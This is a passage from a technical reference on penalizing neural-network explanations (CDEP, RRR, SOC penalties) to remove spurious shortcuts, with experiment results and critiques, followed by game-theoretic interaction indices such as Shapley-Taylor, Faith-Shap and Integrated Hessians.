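Training adjusts the weights by differentiating the loss with respect to them. In RRR the loss already contains a derivative, so the software has to differentiate a derivative. For a network with one hidden neuron, $f = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, the gradient with respect to $x$ is $vw$ when $wx$ is positive. To penalize that gradient, the software computes it with a backward pass, then differentiates through that pass to find how $v$ and $w$ affect it.

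The CD score of $x$ in the same network is $v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$. The forward pass computes this score directly, so training on it takes only one ordinary backward pass. Rieger and colleagues also say that gradient penalties require every component of the network to be twice differentiable, but this is not strictly necessary in practice, since Ross and colleagues trained networks with ReLUs, which are not differentiable at zero.

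CDEP saves the most computation when a researcher adjusts only the last few layers of a network that another team has already trained. The early layers are frozen, so the $\beta$ and $\gamma$ values they output for a given image and patch never change. The researcher can compute these values once, store them and train only the small remaining network. *Re CDEP*, a later TensorFlow reimplementation, computes and stores them in a separate step before training. A penalty on pixel gradients can't skip the frozen layers so easily, because those gradients pass through them at every training step.

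CDEP loses this advantage when no layers are frozen. Erion and colleagues reran the skin cancer experiment described below with code from the CDEP repository, but trained the whole VGG-16 network. CDEP was slower than both RRR and expected gradients, and it used more memory, so their graphics card could hold only four images at a time, fewer than with either of the other methods.

The costs that Rieger and colleagues measured on Decoy MNIST, where they trained the whole network, agree with this:

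| | Ordinary training | CDEP | RRR | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per pass through the data | 4.7 | 17.1 | 11.2 | 17.8 |
| Peak graphics memory (GB) | 0.027 | 0.068 | 0.046 | 0.046 |

These figures are from the 2020 version of the paper. The 2019 version reported 821 seconds and 3.15 GB for expected gradients, figures that Erion and colleagues attributed to errors in the reimplementation. Singh and colleagues still describe CDEP in their 2021 chapter as often orders of magnitude faster and more memory-efficient than gradient-based methods.

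One CD pass scores one group, so penalizing every pixel separately would take an extra forward pass for each pixel, whereas a single backward pass gives all the gradients. CDEP is therefore a good choice for penalizing a few known groups in a partly frozen network, provided CD rules exist for its layers.

### Skin lesions with coloured patches

The main experiment uses 21,654 photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), of which 19,372 show benign lesions. About half of the benign photographs contain a colourful patch, such as a sticking plaster, and none of the malignant ones do. A network can therefore score well by associating patches with benign lesions.

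Rieger and colleagues started with a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, froze its convolutional layers and trained the rest, with a target of zero for the patches. They tested the result on photographs without patches and measured the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random malignant image as more suspicious than a random benign one. A coin toss would score 0.5. The published figures changed between versions:

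| Version | Ordinary training | Patched images dropped from training | RRR | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 2020 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 2021 chapter | 0.93 | not given | 0.76 | 0.95 |

CDEP scores highest in every version, beating ordinary training by 0.02 or 0.03. In the 2020 version, it beats dropping the patched images by 0.01. Dropping the images requires no new method, but it discards about half of the benign examples, which could hurt performance more on a smaller dataset.

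The RRR figures are weak evidence about whether gradient penalties work. Memory limits forced the researchers to use batches of 16 images and a learning rate of 0.00001, compared with 0.01 for the main runs, and they did little tuning. RRR with $\lambda_1$ set to zero is ordinary training, so a well-tuned RRR run should not score much worse than that. The drop from 0.87 to 0.75 therefore suggests poor settings. Rieger and colleagues nevertheless concluded in 2019 that penalizing gradients doesn't help with "higher-order features".

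A low CD score for the patches after training is also weak evidence that the network relies less on them, because the training pushed that score down. The researchers therefore drew heat maps with GradCAM, a different, gradient-based method, and these also showed less weight on the patches.

The experiment can't test the dangerous case, a malignant lesion beside a patch, because the dataset contains none. Photographs without patches show how well the network classifies lesions by themselves, but not whether a patch would still cause it to classify a malignant lesion as benign.

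CDEP also removes only what the user has marked. By a rough count, 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones include a ruler or other measure, because doctors often record the size of a lesion they think is cancerous. Both the ordinary network and the CDEP network learned to use the ruler. The marked features must also be located in thousands of images. Here a program looked for regions whose colour differed from "the typical caucasian skin tone", a rule that would presumably go wrong on darker skin.

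### Coloured digits and decoy squares

ColorMNIST gives each digit its own colour in training and inverts the colours in the test set. A network that has learned colours instead of shapes will be wrong nearly every time. Ordinary training produced a test accuracy of 0.2%, well below the 10% expected from guessing.

Here the colour is in the same pixels as the shape, so there is no patch to mask. Rieger and colleagues reasoned that a single pixel has a colour but no shape, so they penalized the CD scores of individual pixels but not those of groups. To reduce computation, they sampled a few pixels for each batch from places where digits usually have ink. Mean accuracy over 30 runs rose to 31.0%. With RRR it stayed at 0.2%. Expected gradients reached 10.0%, but only when the penalty was so strong that the network gave the same answer for every image.

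This is the paper's best evidence for using CD instead of a gradient. A pixel's gradient measures its effect with the rest of the image in place, so penalizing it probably discourages the network from using shape as well as colour. CD, by contrast, leaves much of a pixel's joint effect with other pixels in the remainder. But at 31% accuracy, the network still misreads more than two thirds of the digits. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that converting the images to a single colour channel would solve the problem completely.

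On Decoy MNIST, where the spurious feature has a fixed shape and place, the simpler penalty, RRR, did slightly better than CDEP. Ordinary training scored 60.1%, CDEP 97.2%, expected gradients 97.8% and RRR 99.0%. RRR also beat CDEP on decoy digits in a later comparison, *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022). In 2019 the researchers wrote that they had chosen $\lambda$ by accuracy on the test data, but in 2020 they reported the same four accuracies and wrote that they had used validation data. Either way, the comparison assumes that the user can recognize a good $\lambda$, which is hard when all the available data contain the decoy.

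### Film reviews with planted words

For text, Rieger and colleagues planted misleading words in the SST film reviews and trained LSTMs on three altered versions:

| Planted signal | Share of reviews | Ordinary training | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "text" in positive reviews, "video" in negative | 100% | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "a" only in positive reviews, "the" only in negative | 27% | 57.8% | 68.2% |
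| "she" only in positive reviews, "he" only in negative | 2% | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The columns on the right give accuracy on test reviews without the planted pattern. For the pronouns, they include only reviews that contain "he" or "she", so that row is probably based on few reviews.

The gains of 10 to 19 percentage points are large, but the repair looks incomplete. Although the paper gives no figure for the same LSTM trained on unaltered reviews, the LSTM in the ACD study reached 85.8% on SST, about 10 points above the best result here for a signal planted in every review. The articles were the hardest to fix, possibly because "a" and "the" are part of the sentence around them. Much of their effect may therefore come from combinations with other words, which a penalty on the word's own score doesn't cover.

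The experiment does not compare penalizing CD scores with RRR, expected gradients, or the easier option of deleting the planted words. It shows that penalizing CD scores works in an LSTM, but not whether another penalty would work as well.

### Raising the weight on race

The remaining test pushes a score up, whereas the others push a score towards zero. It uses COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will commit another crime within two years. Rieger and colleagues restricted the data to people recorded as black or white and measured what they call the wrongful conviction rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the model would have recommended for incarceration.

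| Training | Accuracy | Rate for black defendants | Rate for white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.8% | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Race hidden | 68.5% | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| CDEP, more weight on race | 68.8% | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Hiding race barely changes the disparity, because other features, such as age, differ between the groups. The researchers therefore encouraged the network to give race and its interactions more weight, so that it could learn how the other features relate to race. A young age might then affect the prediction differently in each group.

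Error rates fell for both groups and accuracy held steady, but it is less clear that the model treated the groups more equally. The gap between their error rates shrank from 0.25 to 0.19, but hiding race had already reduced it to 0.21, and the rates for black defendants varied by about 0.04 between runs. Black defendants were still almost twice as likely to receive a wrongful recommendation. A system that deliberately uses race to recommend incarceration would also raise legal and moral objections, whatever its error rates. The researchers leave the proper definition of fairness outside the scope of their work.

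### What a zero score guarantees

CDEP assumes that a feature with a CD score of zero has little effect on the output. The assumption can fail in a network with a single unit. (The example is this reference's own and does not come from a published paper.) Let the unit measure how malignant a lesion looks, and let a patch reduce the result:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{lesion} - \text{patch})$$

Suppose the lesion contributes $3$ and the patch $-2$ to the input of a ReLU, so the output is $1$. CD scores the patch by applying the ReLU to the patch's contribution alone, which gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2)=0$. If the target for the raw score is zero, the CDEP penalty is therefore zero, even though removing the patch raises the output from $1$ to $3$.

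| | Lesion 3, patch 2 | Lesion 3, patch 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0 |
| Output without the patch | 3 | 3 |
| CD score of the patch | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient for the patch | −1 | 0 |
| CD remainder when the lesion is the group | −2 | −3 |

More training would not help. If the patch enters with weight $-w$, its CD score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2w)$, which is zero for every positive $w$. The CD penalty is therefore the same however heavily the network relies on the patch, so it does not push $w$ down. A gradient penalty would push $w$ towards zero in the first column, where the gradient is −1, but not in the second, where the patch suppresses the unit entirely and the gradient is zero. It can still reduce $w$ through other images in which the lesion outweighs the patch.

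The blind spot depends on where the network does the subtraction. If the network detects the patch with a separate neuron and subtracts that neuron's output later, as in $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{lesion})-\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{patch})$, CD gives the patch a score of −2 and the penalty works. CDEP's 97.2% accuracy on Decoy MNIST suggests that hidden suppression was not a serious problem there. The ISIC test doesn't provide similar evidence, because a patch that suppresses signs of cancer would cause errors on images of cancerous lesions with patches, and the dataset has none.

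The last row of the table suggests a possible fix. The user could choose everything except the patch as the group, instead of the patch itself, and push the remainder $\gamma$ towards zero. In a network without biases or max-pooling, that remainder is exactly the change in output caused by adding the patch, so penalizing it would catch both cases above with one CD pass. No experiment from 2019 or 2020 tested this. A simpler check, which works for any penalty, is to paste patches onto malignant images after training and see whether the predictions change.

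## Later uses and tests of explanation penalties, 2020–2026

Rieger and colleagues planted the misleading words in their film reviews, but hate speech classifiers learn a similar shortcut from ordinary data. Words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "black" are common in hateful posts, so a classifier may flag any text that contains them. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) tried to correct this in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* by penalizing the SOC scores of such words.

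### Group names in hate speech classifiers

The researchers trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, of which 2,027 were hateful. They picked 25 group names from the words that a simple linear classifier weighted most heavily, and added a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}'$ is the usual classification loss, $S$ is the list of names, and $\phi(w)$ is the SOC score of name $w$ in post $x$. The score is the average effect of masking the name, taken over sampled surrounding words. Kennedy and colleagues considered the explanation methods in earlier penalties either incompatible with BERT or too slow. Their method made each pass through the data take about four times as long and used 7% more memory.

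To measure false positives, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contain the names and assumed that none was hate speech. A classifier that never flagged anything would score perfectly on these articles, so they also tested on 1,586 Gab posts. In the table, precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, and F1 combines the two. All figures are percentages, averaged over ten runs.

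| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positives on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 22.2 |
| Names deleted | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 10.2 |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 60.6 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 10.6 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 16.8 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 9.9 |

The stronger SOC penalty more than halves the false positives and lowers F1 by about one point. Deleting the names from every post reduces false positives by about as much, but the classifier misses more hate speech. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that SOC does better because it averages out the effect of a name's surroundings, so the network can still learn that a name is hateful in some contexts and harmless in others.

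They repeated the experiment on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, with ten names. The false positive rate started at only 7.7% and fell to 6.1% with the weaker penalty and 4.6% with the stronger one. F1 stayed at about 55%.

The gains were smaller when another team reran the code. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, found that the weaker penalty reduced false positives from 29.5% to 25.4% for the Gab classifier, while F1 rose from 60.1% to 64.2%. Deleting the names reduced false positives much further, to 15.7%, but F1 fell to 57.8%. For the Stormfront classifier, false positives rose slightly under the stronger penalty, from 8.1% to 9.1%. The team had slower hardware and no time for repeated SOC runs, so the increase on Stormfront could be noise. The penalty's advantage over deletion on Gab is better supported, though in the rerun it was a trade-off between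 missed hate speech and false alarms.

### Scoring frequencies instead of pixels

*Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology* (Singh, Ha and colleagues, 2020) introduced transformation importance (TRIM), which scores features such as an image's frequencies in a network trained on pixels. Words and patches of a skin photograph are meaningful units, but individual pixels mean little in much scientific data, so researchers think in terms of other features. In an image, low frequencies carry the broad patterns and high frequencies carry the fine detail.

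Let $T$ be a transformation that can be reversed, so that $s = T(x)$ describes the same input in the new features. The network's output as a function of those features is

$$f'(s) = f\big(T^{-1}(s)\big)$$

and TRIM applies an attribution method to $f'$. With CD, the user marks the features of interest with a mask $M$ of ones and zeros, and the calculation starts from

$$\beta_0 = T^{-1}\big(M \odot T(x)\big), \qquad \gamma_0 = x - \beta_0$$

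After that, the layer rules are the same as before. For example, a made-up two-pixel image with values 3 and 1 is the sum of an even brightness, (2, 2), and a contrast, (1, −1). If a network returns the first pixel minus the second, the pixels score 3 and −1, while brightness scores 0 and contrast scores 2. The brightness and contrast scores make it clear that the network responds only to contrast.

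Singh and colleagues applied TRIM to a network that estimates how much matter the universe contains. Its inputs are maps of mass, which cosmologists infer from the way mass bends the light of distant galaxies. They trained the network on 100,000 simulated maps, and it explained 92% of the variance in matter density on test maps, but they worried that it might have learned quirks of the simulation. According to the CD scores, the network relied most on a band of fairly high frequencies. This band avoids most of the chance variation between maps, which affects lower frequencies, and the effects of the simulation's limited resolution, which appear at higher ones. It also roughly corresponds to the size of galaxy clusters, which are very sensitive to the matter density.

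This is reassuring, but it is an interpretation made after seeing the scores. Filtering out the band and measuring the change in the network's predictions would be a stronger test.

They also ran a test with a known answer. In each of 500 artificial datasets, the label depended only on whether the strength of one frequency was above its median. All four methods tested usually ranked that frequency first. CD failed to do so in 0.4% of datasets, compared with 3.6% for DeepLIFT (the method of Shrikumar and colleagues), 4.0% for SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and 4.2% for integrated gradients. Because a single frequency determined the label, the test didn't involve interactions, which are the main reason to use CD.

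### Learning a simple model from the scores

CDEP changes a network so that its explanation matches what the user wants. Adaptive wavelet distillation leaves the network alone and looks for features that make its explanation short. A wavelet is a brief wave-like pattern. Sliding it along a signal and stretching it to different scales produces a list of coefficients, which measure how well the pattern matches the signal at each place and scale. Scientists usually choose a standard wavelet. Ha, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations*, learn its shape from a trained network $f$ by minimizing

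$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat x_i\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_i W(h,g,x_i;\lambda) \;+\; \mu\sum_i \big\lVert \mathrm{TRIM}_{\Psi,f}(\Psi x_i)\big\rVert_1$$

over two short filters, $h$ and $g$, which determine the wavelet. The first term measures the error in rebuilding each of the $m$ signals $x_i$ from its coefficients $\Psi x_i$. The second keeps the wavelet mathematically valid and favours small coefficients. The third, with weight $\mu$, penalizes the TRIM scores of the coefficients, so that only a few of them matter to the network's prediction. The researchers then fit a simple model to the coefficients and discard the network.

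Although the penalty could use any attribution method, the experiments used gradients, so they don't test CD. The gradient version also requires differentiating a derivative, which Ha and colleagues acknowledge takes a lot of computation for large networks.

One of their two applications is in cell biology. Cells take in material by folding a piece of their outer membrane inward. A protein called clathrin builds up around the fold, and a second protein, auxilin, arrives only if the process succeeds. The researchers trained an LSTM to predict the auxilin signal from 40 measurements of clathrin brightness over time, then replaced it with a linear model that uses 30 wavelet coefficients.

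On test data, the LSTM explained 23.7% of the variance and a standard wavelet 19.7%. The learned wavelet explained about a tenth more variance than the LSTM and ran more than 200 times faster. Singh and colleagues report in their 2021 chapter that a wavelet learned without the penalty on attributions explained 23.1%. Most of the improvement over the standard wavelet therefore came from adapting the wavelet to the data, but the learned wavelet beat the LSTM only with the penalty. Its shape responds to a large build-up of clathrin followed by a sharp drop, the pattern biologists expect in a successful event. All of these models leave about three quarters of the variance unexplained.

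In the other application, the researchers used the learned wavelet as a filter to find peaks in the maps of mass, then predicted the matter density from those peaks. The typical error was 0.0103, 11% lower than the network's 0.0116. The same procedure with the best standard filter they tried had an error of 0.0126, so counting peaks is not enough by itself to beat the network. These results are good evidence that attribution scores can help build a better simple model, at least when experts already know roughly what kind of pattern matters.

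### A comparison of six methods

Both of those applications came from the Berkeley group that developed CD. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2023), who had no part in developing CDEP, compared it with five other ways of correcting a network. Three of these penalize other kinds of explanation: RRR uses gradients, RRR-G uses GradCAM heat maps, and RBR uses influence functions, which estimate how training examples affect the network. HINT instead rewards the network for attending to the right region. The last method, counterexamples, adds copies of the training images in which random values replace the spurious region.

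They tested the methods on the decoy digits, on pictures of clothing with the same grey squares, and on the ISIC skin photographs. The table gives average percentage accuracy over five runs on test images where the spurious feature no longer helps.

| Training | Decoy digits | Decoy clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, images without decoys | 98.8 | 89.1 | – |
| Ordinary | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
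| RRR | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| RRR-G | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| RBR | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |

CDEP greatly improves accuracy on both decoy datasets, but on the clothing images it recovers only about 60% of the accuracy lost to the decoys, whereas RRR recovers all of it. No method improves accuracy on the skin photographs, although Rieger and colleagues had reported a small gain for CDEP there. The two studies used different measures and data splits, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the benefit on real medical images is evidently small or fragile.

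Friedrich and colleagues got a more worrying result when they gave the methods the wrong mask. In one test they marked a small rectangle at the top or bottom edge of each image, where there was neither a decoy nor anything useful, and in another they marked nothing. Neither mask contains information about the decoy, so accuracy should not change. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with ordinary training, in percentage points.

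| Mask | RRR, digits | CDEP, digits | RRR, clothing | CDEP, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +19.9 | +18.2 | +31.1 | +18.4 |
| Irrelevant | +3.3 | +17.8 | +1.4 | +12.2 |
| Empty | +1.0 | +3.5 | +1.3 | +6.0 |

On the digits, CDEP did almost as well with a useless mask as with the correct one. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that it fails this check and that its reliability is in doubt. (The gains with an empty mask are within the variation between runs.)

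The CD rules make the result hard to explain. The edges of the digit images are black, and if the software represents black as zero, a black rectangle contributes nothing to any neuron and gets no share of any bias. Its CD score is then zero whatever the weights are, so a penalty on that score can't affect what the network learns. The gain may therefore come from the way the software scaled the pixels or implemented the penalty, but the study didn't establish the cause. Until the cause is known, a rise in accuracy under CDEP is weak evidence that the user's mask caused it.

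Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of the spurious region different explanation methods highlighted after training. On the skin photographs, CDEP reduced the share highlighted by GradCAM from 35% to 5%, consistent with Rieger and colleagues' heat maps. But the share highlighted by LIME, which explains a prediction by randomly altering the input and fitting a linear model, rose from 64% to 67%. The GradCAM evidence for CDEP is therefore less convincing than it looked in 2020.

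People usually discover a shortcut after training, so Friedrich and colleagues also added each correction to a network that had already learned the decoys. The network recovered with every method except CDEP and RBR. CDEP needed a penalty weight of 1,000,000 to work on the decoys, compared with 10 or 100 for RRR, and such large weights made training unstable. CDEP took about as long to train as RRR and used the most graphics memory of the six methods.

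### Flat at the training examples but not between them

Even a penalty that works as intended has a limitation, because it applies only at the training examples. Take the invented function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + \cos(2\pi x_2)$$

where $x_2$ is the spurious feature, and suppose it is 0 or ½ in every training example. The gradient for $x_2$ is zero at both values, so a gradient penalty finds nothing to correct. Yet moving $x_2$ from 0 to ½ changes the output by 2.

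Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, make this argument formally. For a type of model called a Gaussian process, they prove that zero gradients at the training points ensure robustness only if the whole function is very smooth. Forcing a network to be that smooth can make it worse at its task. They propose changing the marked features during training and requiring the prediction to stay correct:

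$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big\{ \ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n), y_n\big) \Big\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss, $m_n$ marks the irrelevant features of example $n$, and $\kappa$ limits the size of the change $\epsilon$. Finding the worst change exactly is too hard, so the software averages over random changes, searches for one that raises the loss, or computes a bound on the loss.

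The theorem concerns gradients, but CDEP has the same weakness because it also penalizes scores only on the training images. Perturbation would also help detect the patch's effect in the $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{lesion} - \text{patch})$ example, which CDEP misses, because changing the patch changes the output unless the patch has already reduced the unit's output to zero.

Perturbation works less well when there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear model with $D$ spurious inputs that each equal the label exactly and one valid input that equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. After training with random perturbations, the valid input gets a weight of

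$$\frac{K}{K + D}$$

With $K = 10$, that is 0.5 for ten spurious inputs but 0.1 for ninety, because the random changes to many inputs largely cancel out. This matters for images, where a mask can cover hundreds of pixels. Their best results came from combining perturbation with a gradient penalty, so the two approaches are complementary. The combination reduced errors by 20–90% compared with the best earlier method.

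### Why not just remove the feature?

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, object to explanation penalties in general. They argue that a network penalized for using one spurious feature can switch to another, so the penalty does not train it to use the right features. They also argue that if people already know about a spurious feature, they can remove it from the data and train on the clean data instead.

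The skin cancer experiments provide evidence for the first point, since the network trained with CDEP ignored the patches but used the rulers. Tao and Shokri instead mark the region that justifies the label, such as the beak when two bird species otherwise look alike. Training alternates between ordinary training on the labels and adjusting one extra layer so that the network's internal features for the whole image resemble those for the marked region alone. Keeping the steps separate prevents the two losses from pulling the weights in opposite directions.

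They tested whether networks had learned the intended rule by altering the images in ways that kept the rule valid. For example, after training on 100 images of triangles pointing up or down, a network had to judge which way a pentagon cut from a triangle was pointing. Accuracy was 67% with ordinary training, 61% with a gradient penalty and 86% with their method (guessing would give 50%). The experiments used small networks on two artificial datasets and one of birds. RRR was the only explanation penalty they tested, so the results are not direct evidence about CDEP.

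Removing a decoy that occupies its own corner of the image is simpler than penalizing its use with CDEP, and at least as good. In Friedrich and colleagues' comparison on clothing images, training without the decoy squares gave 89.1% accuracy, against 76.7% for CDEP. Replacing the squares with random values gave 87.7%.

Removing a shortcut from the data is harder when it also removes useful examples, as dropping every skin photograph with a patch would. Painting over the patches keeps the photographs, but if only photographs of benign lesions have painted areas, the paint becomes a new shortcut. To prevent this, someone would also have to paint similar areas on the photographs of malignant lesions.

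Removing a feature is harder still when it is part of the valid evidence. Whether a post is hateful often depends on what it says about a group, so the group's name can't simply be deleted. The case for a penalty is strongest here, and the Gab results support it, since deleting the names lowered recall by about seven points and the SOC penalties did not lower it. The SOC penalty's advantage comes from letting the network combine a name with its context. CD scores should allow something similar, because they leave much of a word's joint effect in the remainder, but the hate speech studies did not test them.

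### Features nobody suspected

Both removal and penalties require someone to know what the spurious feature is. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, therefore treats detection as a necessary step before mitigation. Explanations seem like a natural way to detect spurious features. Kennedy and colleagues found their group names partly by looking at which words had the highest scores, and Friedrich and colleagues noticed from the heat maps of a corrected skin cancer network that it was using the dark corners of some photographs.

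Such successes don't show how often explanations miss a problem. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted spurious signals in images, so they knew which networks relied on them, and tested whether explanations would alert a user who didn't know what to look for. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some heat maps also wrongly suggested that a normal network depended on a spurious signal. A user who finds nothing suspicious in the explanations therefore has little reason to conclude that the network is sound.

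Some researchers have recently tried to find shortcuts without relying on a person to spot them. *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, from 2025, describes a system that detects and reduces shortcuts in transformers with little human labelling. It improved average accuracy and accuracy on the groups of examples that shortcuts harm most. Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activations into more specific features, to isolate a spurious signal without retraining the network. These approaches help find the shortcut, a step that CDEP leaves to the user, and they use the network's internal features instead of scores for its inputs.

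## Interaction scores from game theory, from 1999 to language models

CD and the penalties built on it need a network's weights and a rule for every kind of layer. Another family of methods needs only the model's outputs. The user hides some of the input features, runs the model, records the output, and repeats this with other features hidden. The same code works on an LSTM, an image network or a language model whose weights are secret. The scores come from game theory, with the features as players and the output as the value a group of players produces together.

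As before, $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are visible. For two features $i$ and $j$ and a set $T$ of other visible features, the basic quantity is

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T\cup\{i,j\}) - v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\}) + v(T)$$

For "not good" with no other words, this is the interaction of −3. In a longer sentence, the result can change with $T$, so a single score for the pair has to average over contexts. The main indices differ in how they average and how they handle effects involving three or more features.

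### Three indices and their axioms

The oldest of the three is the Shapley interaction index. For a group $S$ among $d$ features forming the set $N$, it is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(d-|S|-|T|)!}{(d-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S v(T)$$

where $\Delta_S$ extends the pair formula to larger groups. The fraction comes from treating $S$ as a single player and putting all players in random order, with $T$ as the features that come first. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, derived it from four axioms. Linearity means that the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of their scores. A dummy feature, which never interacts with anything, gets no interaction score, and symmetry gives interchangeable features equal scores. The recursive axiom fixes the score of a pair as the Shapley value of one feature when the other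 is always present, minus its value when the other is absent. "Good" is worth −1 with "not" and 2 without it, a difference of −3.

These scores don't add up to the output. The Shapley values of "not" and "good", −2 and 0.5, already account for the full −1.5, and adding the pair's −3 gives −4.5. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, therefore dropped the recursive axiom and required efficiency, meaning that the scores of all groups up to a chosen size $k$ sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. Groups smaller than $k$ get $\Delta_S v(\varnothing)$, their effect with everything else hidden. Groups of size $k$ get

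$$I_k(S) = \frac{k}{d}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{\Delta_S v(T)}{\binom{d-1}{|T|}}$$

Efficiency and the three basic axioms still allow many indices. Dhamdhere and colleagues add an "interaction distribution" axiom, under which a pure interaction among more than $k$ features contributes only to groups of size $k$ and not to smaller groups.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, consider that axiom unnatural and start from regression instead. They choose scores $E_T$ for groups of up to $k$ features so that the scores inside any visible set $S$ come as close as possible to the model's output:

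$$\min_{E}\ \sum_{S\subseteq N}\mu(S)\Big(v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\ |T|\le k}E_T\Big)^2$$

The weights $\mu$ are infinite for the empty and the full input, so the regression must fit those two inputs exactly. Only one set of weights makes a regression of this kind satisfy linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency together. With $k=1$, these weights give the ordinary Shapley values.

On "not good", all three indices give the pair −3, because there are no other words to average over. They separate once three features act together. Suppose that each of three words adds 1 to a logit, and that all three together add a bonus of 6, for a total of 9. With groups of at most two words, the scores are:

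| Index | Each word | Each pair | Sum | Conditions beyond linearity, dummy and symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 3 | 3 | 18 | Recursive |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1 | 2 | 9 | Efficiency, interaction distribution |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 3 | 9 | Efficiency, closest fit |

(The example adapts one by Dhamdhere and colleagues. The Faith-Shap row follows from its formula.)

Shapley–Taylor correctly gives each word the 1 it adds alone, but its scores add up to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 for any two words, when the true output is 2. Faith-Shap predicts 0 for one word and 3 for two, when the true outputs are 1 and 2, but its total squared error is half that of Shapley–Taylor. Pairwise scores can't fully represent a three-way effect, and the axioms only determine which predictions absorb the error.

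The choice of index can reverse the sign of an interaction score. Tsai and colleagues imagine 11 people working on a task that needs at least two. Each person adds 1 to the result, and each pair loses 0.1 through friction. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 per person and −0.091 per pair, close to the values used to build the example. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0, since nobody achieves anything alone, and divides the total of 5.5 among the 55 pairs. Each pair therefore gets +0.1, which makes friction look like cooperation. For a majority vote among three people, the Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0 and the trio −2, which Dhamdhere and colleagues call non-intuitive.

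### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, reach pairwise scores through gradients. Integrated gradients turns a differentiable model into a score for feature $i$, and that score is itself a differentiable function of the input. So they apply integrated gradients a second time, to measure how much feature $j$ contributed to the score of feature $i$. For two different features this gives

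$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

The method takes its name from the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. The interaction scores, including each feature's score with itself, add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces whose second derivatives are zero, so the method replaces each ReLU with a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, which requires no retraining.

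Their example is "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, classified the sentence as positive with 98.2% confidence, and the method gave "not" and "bad" a positive interaction. A simpler convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

However, the scores don't isolate an interaction completely. For example, the smooth function $-0.5n + 2g - 3ng$ has the same four values as the "not good" table. Its second derivative is −3 and the double integral of $\alpha\beta$ is ¼, so $\Gamma_{ng}$ is −0.75. Counting the pair in both orders gives −1.5, half of the true interaction. The other half goes into the words' own scores, leaving "good" with 1.25 instead of 2.

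Janizek and colleagues also ran one of the few direct comparisons with CD. They simulated data whose labels were sums of known pairwise interactions, trained a network that predicted them almost perfectly, and removed interactions in the order each method ranked them. Prediction error rose faster with the Integrated Hessians ranking than with the CD ranking, for all five kinds of interaction they tried. The features were plain numbers and the network was small, so the test doesn't show which method is better on text. Integrated Hessians is slower than its rivals with few features but faster with hundreds, because a graphics card can compute many second derivatives in parallel.

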